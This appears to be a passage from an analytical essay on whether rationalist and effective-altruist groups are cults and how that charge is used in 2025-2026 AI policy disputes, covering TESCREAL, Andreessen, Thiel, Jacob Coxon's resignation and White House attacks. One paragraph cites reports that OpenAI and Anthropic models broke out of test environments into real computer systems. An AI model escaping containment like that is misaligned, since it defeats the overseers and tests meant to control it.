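Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have harmed nobody. Whether that is a lot depends on how many shared houses, camps and small organisations rationalists have started. Six would be one in five if the total were 30, but one in a hundred if it were 600. Nobody has counted them, and the groups that ended uneventfully are the easiest to miss.

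The killings pose the same problem. Suppose that 10,000 people belonged to the community for fifteen years, or 150,000 person-years. At roughly the recent American rate of six homicides a year per 100,000 people, that population would produce about nine. At one per 100,000, which might be closer to the rate among well-educated people with office jobs, it would produce one or two. Members of the Zizians are accused of killing four people. That number falls between the two estimates, both of which would double if the community were twice as large.

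Even this treats the four deaths as separate events, although they all involve one group of about ten people. One unusual group can dominate the figures for a small population. The result also depends on whether the Zizians count as rationalists. They learned many of their ideas in the community but had protested against one of its main organisations, and the community has no membership list they could have been removed from.

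Even a high rate would not show that rationalist ideas were the cause. Brennan found that people in the destructive groups were often poor, traumatised, mentally ill or cut off from their families, and such people are more at risk in any community. One reader of the reply to Metz suggested that rationalist arguments are good at helping people escape cults, so the community ends up with many former members of other cults, some of whom relapse. Comparing rationalists with the general population can't separate these explanations. A fairer comparison would be with other movements that attract clever, unhappy young people to an urgent cause, such as radical environmentalism or a new church, and would count the quiet groups in each as carefully as the notorious ones.

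## Who makes the cult charge in politics, and to what end?

The politicians, investors and campaigners who call this community a cult are mostly arguing about AI policy, and few of them have counted destructive groups or interviewed former members. Opposing camps accuse each other, with some directing the charge at people who fear superhuman AI and others at people who want to build it. One academic label covers both groups.

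### Seven ideologies under one label

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, set out the label TESCREAL in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to extropianism and looks forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space. Gebru and Torres argued that the seven form a single bundle that descends from the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century and drives the race to build AGI. They also argued that engineers cannot make AGI safe, because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

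The case for a shared origin is mainly historical. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Funding overlaps too, since the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn both gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and invested early in the AI company DeepMind. The movements are related, but their origins are a poor guide to what their members want now. Huxley also helped found the World Wildlife Fund, and that doesn't make conservation a form of eugenics. The argument about testing is stronger and doesn't depend on history. Karnofsky made a similar point in 2012 about switching on a machine that nobody had been able to test.

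Ozy Brennan, the rationalist who investigated Leverage and the Zizians, accepted in Asterisk that the label has a use. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it will be responsible for deaths AI could have prevented. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting.

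Brennan objected that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held all of them. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres also infers how people will behave from the thought experiments they discuss, such as whether a tiny reduction in extinction risk could justify killing people alive today. Brennan found little evidence that anyone had acted on these arguments, and said that philosophers in the movements usually treat them as paradoxes to resolve.

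Brennan was only half right in thinking that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". Brennan cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. With eight billion people alive, that comes to eight million expected deaths, about as many as malaria causes in thirteen years. If trillions of future people count as well, the extinction risk becomes far more important than malaria. But counting them multiplies the danger from AI by the same amount, so it cannot explain why longtermists worry more about AI than about the climate, and that part of the disagreement is about facts.

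### Andreessen, the accelerationists and the Antichrist

Andreessen had made the cult charge himself in June 2023, but only against people worried about AI risk. In his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he wrote that their concern had "developed into a cult" and belonged to a long Western tradition of millenarianism. He divided them into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after two groups that gained from Prohibition in the United States, Baptists who sincerely thought alcohol was harmful and bootleggers who made money selling it illegally. He thought the bootleggers in AI were executives who wanted regulation to keep out competitors, along with people whose salaries depended on alarm. He added that the believers had no testable hypothesis and that AI has no goals because it isn't alive.

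The complaint about testing is a good one, and people inside the community have made it too. Later events have weakened the point about goals by showing that a program doesn't have to be alive to do something nobody wanted. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Andreessen also has a bootlegger's interest on the other side, since his firm invests in AI companies. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists him and his business partner Ben Horowitz as giving $25 million each to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict regulation of AI.

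Accelerationists are open to the same charge. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", from October 2023, consists largely of sentences that begin "We believe" and includes a list of "patron saints". It calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The founders of effective accelerationism wrote, perhaps half in jest, about following the "will of the universe". Anyone who calls this a faith is relying on its tone and its promise of a transformed world. Andreessen relied on much the same evidence against the pessimists, and neither argument helps establish what AI will do.

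Thiel, who is a Christian, made the charge in religious terms. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy. According to the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian*, which obtained recordings, he argued that the Antichrist would now win power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising to prevent it. He named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type. Thiel had once been among the most generous donors to Yudkowsky's institute.

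The argument has a serious secular version, which is that an authority strong enough to stop everyone on Earth from building superhuman AI might become a tyranny that nobody could remove. People who want a global ban should explain how they would prevent that. But in the theological version the Antichrist is supposed to look benevolent, so if Thiel's listeners apply it to campaigners, no explanation or good conduct can clear them.

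### A resignation and a theory about it

These quarrels involved fairly few people until September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing to build a self-improving superintelligence. Fortune reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Coxon denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt".

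Within days, sceptics were describing it as a planned operation. In *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Ough (2026) reports the case made by Parker Thayer, a researcher. Thayer said that well-known pessimists had shared Coxon's posts in the first few minutes, when sharing does most to spread a post. He traced funding for people like them to networks that include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which Dustin Moskovitz's fortune supports, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn partly funds. Moskovitz and Tallinn have both invested in Anthropic. Thayer also found it suspicious that so many Democrats called for legislation at once.

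The investments are real, and readers should know about them. Ough writes that the two men would say they invested to help steer a company that presented itself as more careful than OpenAI. The rest of the case is weak. People who follow one another and share a fear will spread a frightening post quickly without any plan, and politicians tend to react to something 100 million people have seen shortly before an election. It would also be odd for Anthropic's investors to start a campaign by having Coxon accuse the company of gambling with people's lives while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sceptics reply that regulation would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, which is possible but doesn't show that anyone arranged the resignation.

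Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, agreed with Thayer and called the affair a "psy op (for lack of a better term)". But before the end of the month he also joined calls to slow AI development. He evidently thought a danger could be real even if people were running a campaign about it.

Ben Goertzel had objected to the institute's "Scary Idea" in 2010. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, alleged that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" before he joined either company, and that a network of effective altruists helped him time his exit. If Coxon was already worried, he might have resigned whatever he saw, which weakens one popular version of the story, in which an ordinary programmer took a fresh look at his work and became frightened. But Goertzel also thought the fear "heartfelt", and reported that Coxon left two months before his company shares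 vested. Leaving then seems to have cost Coxon money, which counts against the idea that he gave his warning for financial gain.

### The White House joins in

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, a senior executive at OpenAI, separately suggested that some safety advocates were acting in their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups said the companies and their allies were trying to intimidate critics, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025).

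On Monday 14 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, President Trump described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he grouped fears about AI with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that, two days after Trump's posts, Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's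 resignation. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration's posts as a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

The accusers disagreed about the motive. Trump asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. The sceptics Ough described thought the largest companies wanted rules because only they could afford to comply. Regulation could both hurt and help a company, but anyone who accuses Anthropic of acting from self-interest has to say which effect is larger.

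The most elaborate attack was a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump, which circulated in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. In their words, it tried to paint effective altruism as "a fringe, cultish collective". The memo claimed that the movement puts foreigners before citizens, "shrimp over families" and possible machine minds before Americans. It named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president, among the builders of the movement's network, and noted that Daniela's husband, Karnofsky, once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety. It also listed causes likely to offend conservatives, such as veganism, without tying them directly to Dario Amodei.

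Some of this has a basis. Effective altruists often argue that a person's nationality shouldn't affect how much their suffering matters, and a nationalist can reasonably object. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 70% of respondents to the movement's own 2024 survey placed themselves on the left. But a voter who dislikes these values still has to decide whether AI systems are dangerous, and Curi and Caputo's account of the memo includes no argument about that.

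Anthropic's leaders have answered by denying that they belong to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei told *WIRED* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, her brother has said he isn't a member, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, called effective altruism "not a theme of the organization". These replies are not fully convincing because, as Scribner noted, *Time* had found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. A person can have such ties without holding the movement's views, but the company would be more convincing if it explained what the ties have and haven't influenced.

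Forlini explains the attacks as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit anxiety about AI before Congress could turn it into law. The administration feared losing ground to China and hurting a stock market that depended heavily on AI companies. If the aim was to discredit that anxiety, there was little sign of early success. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The government's position also soon became less clear. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by mid-October a new official body, the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on AI risks, including the risk of losing control of models, and had asked Michael to set up a system for reporting incidents.

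### Who was posting?

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was spreading the attacks on X. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine were long-standing but rose sharply after Coxon resigned.

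Many of the most active accounts had ties to one another, to the White House or to the AI industry. They included those of Andreessen's firm and of the technology podcast *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts, as well as those of the groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reports that a former White House deputy chief of staff runs Innovation Council Action and that Sacks publicly welcomed it. Johnston also found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, as did a few on the left who dismiss the fears as industry hype. He concluded that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

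Johnston showed that well-connected accounts pushed the message hard, but his method can't establish how much of the backlash they caused. He looked for accounts that were promoting the message. A random sample of everyone who used the same phrases would have given a better idea of how many had industry ties. The sudden rise doesn't prove coordination either, because everyone was reacting to the same news, which is also the best answer to Thayer's theory about Coxon. Johnston also didn't run the same search on safety advocates, who might have turned out to be just as closely connected. The argument about liability law is an ordinary policy position that doesn't belong in a list with "doomer cult".

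Johnston is also a party to the dispute. He runs the Midas Project, which the AI newsletter Obsolete describes as an industry watchdog, and OpenAI had subpoenaed the group in 2025 during its legal fight with Musk. But he said that many well-funded groups were trying to publicise the risks of AI and that they deserved scepticism too.

Later evidence supported part of his case. In November his group's publication reported that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money over the past year to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most did not disclose the payments, according to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*. But both sides have spent heavily. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million, but Gage's figures for the 2026 midterm elections show that committees on its side spent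 $27.9 million. Committees that favoured safety rules or opposed the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million, about 60% more.

### The same word from the left

On 17 September, while the administration was attacking people who fear AI, Nathalie Maréchal used the word "cult" against people who are building it. Her essay for Tech Policy Press, *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026), starts with Musk's SpaceX, which sold shares to the public partly on the promise of superintelligence. She argues that billionaires hold bizarre beliefs about all-powerful machines, uploaded minds and successors to humanity, and that these beliefs serve to justify replacing human workers and democratic government. She draws on Gebru and Torres but doesn't insist on their acronym, which she says puts some of her colleagues off.

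Her claim about money is the easiest to check, because companies have to tell investors in writing what they expect to build. She is also right that many politicians repeat forecasts about AI without asking where they came from. Her account of the beliefs is less reliable. She says AGI's builders expect it to be sentient, all-knowing and all-powerful, but most definitions cover only what a machine can do, and Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine didn't require it to be conscious. She also makes serious allegations about Musk's political conduct, but they would be just as serious if he had never thought about superintelligence, and they are not evidence about other people who expect it.

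The accusers choose different targets, but each combines claims about what people believe, what they do and who pays them:

| Accuser | Target | Beliefs | Conduct | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Torres | Builders of AGI and related movements | A utopia with roots in eugenics | Building systems that nobody can test | Rich donors fund both movements and companies |
| Andreessen | People who warn of AI risk | An untestable apocalypse | Demanding extreme restrictions | Salaries reward alarm, and big firms gain from rules |
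| Thayer, in Ough | Coxon's supporters | Exaggerated fear of extinction | A coordinated publicity operation | Investors in Anthropic fund pessimists |
| The memo, in Curi and Caputo | Effective altruists and the Amodeis | Strangers, animals and machines before Americans | Building an "AI-doom pipeline" | Ties between Anthropic and philanthropy |
| Maréchal | Musk and other technology billionaires | Machine gods and uploaded minds | Undermining work and democracy | Huge investments that rest on the beliefs |

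None of the political critics who use the word "cult" claims to have shown that the people they describe live in a high-control group. The word mostly makes those people's beliefs sound too foolish to examine, and makes it sound as if the money explains those beliefs.

### How much a conflict of interest proves

A conflict of interest matters when people ask to be believed on their word. Suppose an expert is 90% likely to warn the public if AI is dangerous and 30% likely to if it isn't. Her warning should triple the odds that AI is dangerous, so a listener who began at 20% should move to about 43%. If her funding makes her 90% likely to give the warning in either case, the listener should stay at 20%, because the warning isn't evidence either way. The same is true of reassurance from an investor who would offer it whatever the facts were.

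A speaker's interests matter most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as what Coxon saw inside two secretive companies, and much less for arguments or measurements that other people can examine. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, challenged several groups that publicise the dangers of AI over their funding. A reader who learns who funds these groups has a good reason to check their work more carefully, but can't tell from the funding alone whether the work is wrong.

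The attacks on METR involve both kinds of claim. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) calls it Anthropic's favoured outside evaluator, and objects to its chief executive's support for open borders and to its work with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government. The chief executive's views on borders don't affect how long a programming task takes, and rival researchers can time tasks of their own. But some people want the law to place evaluators like METR inside AI companies, where they would see things nobody else could verify. Legislators considering that would need to know who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them, and whether a company can choose its own.
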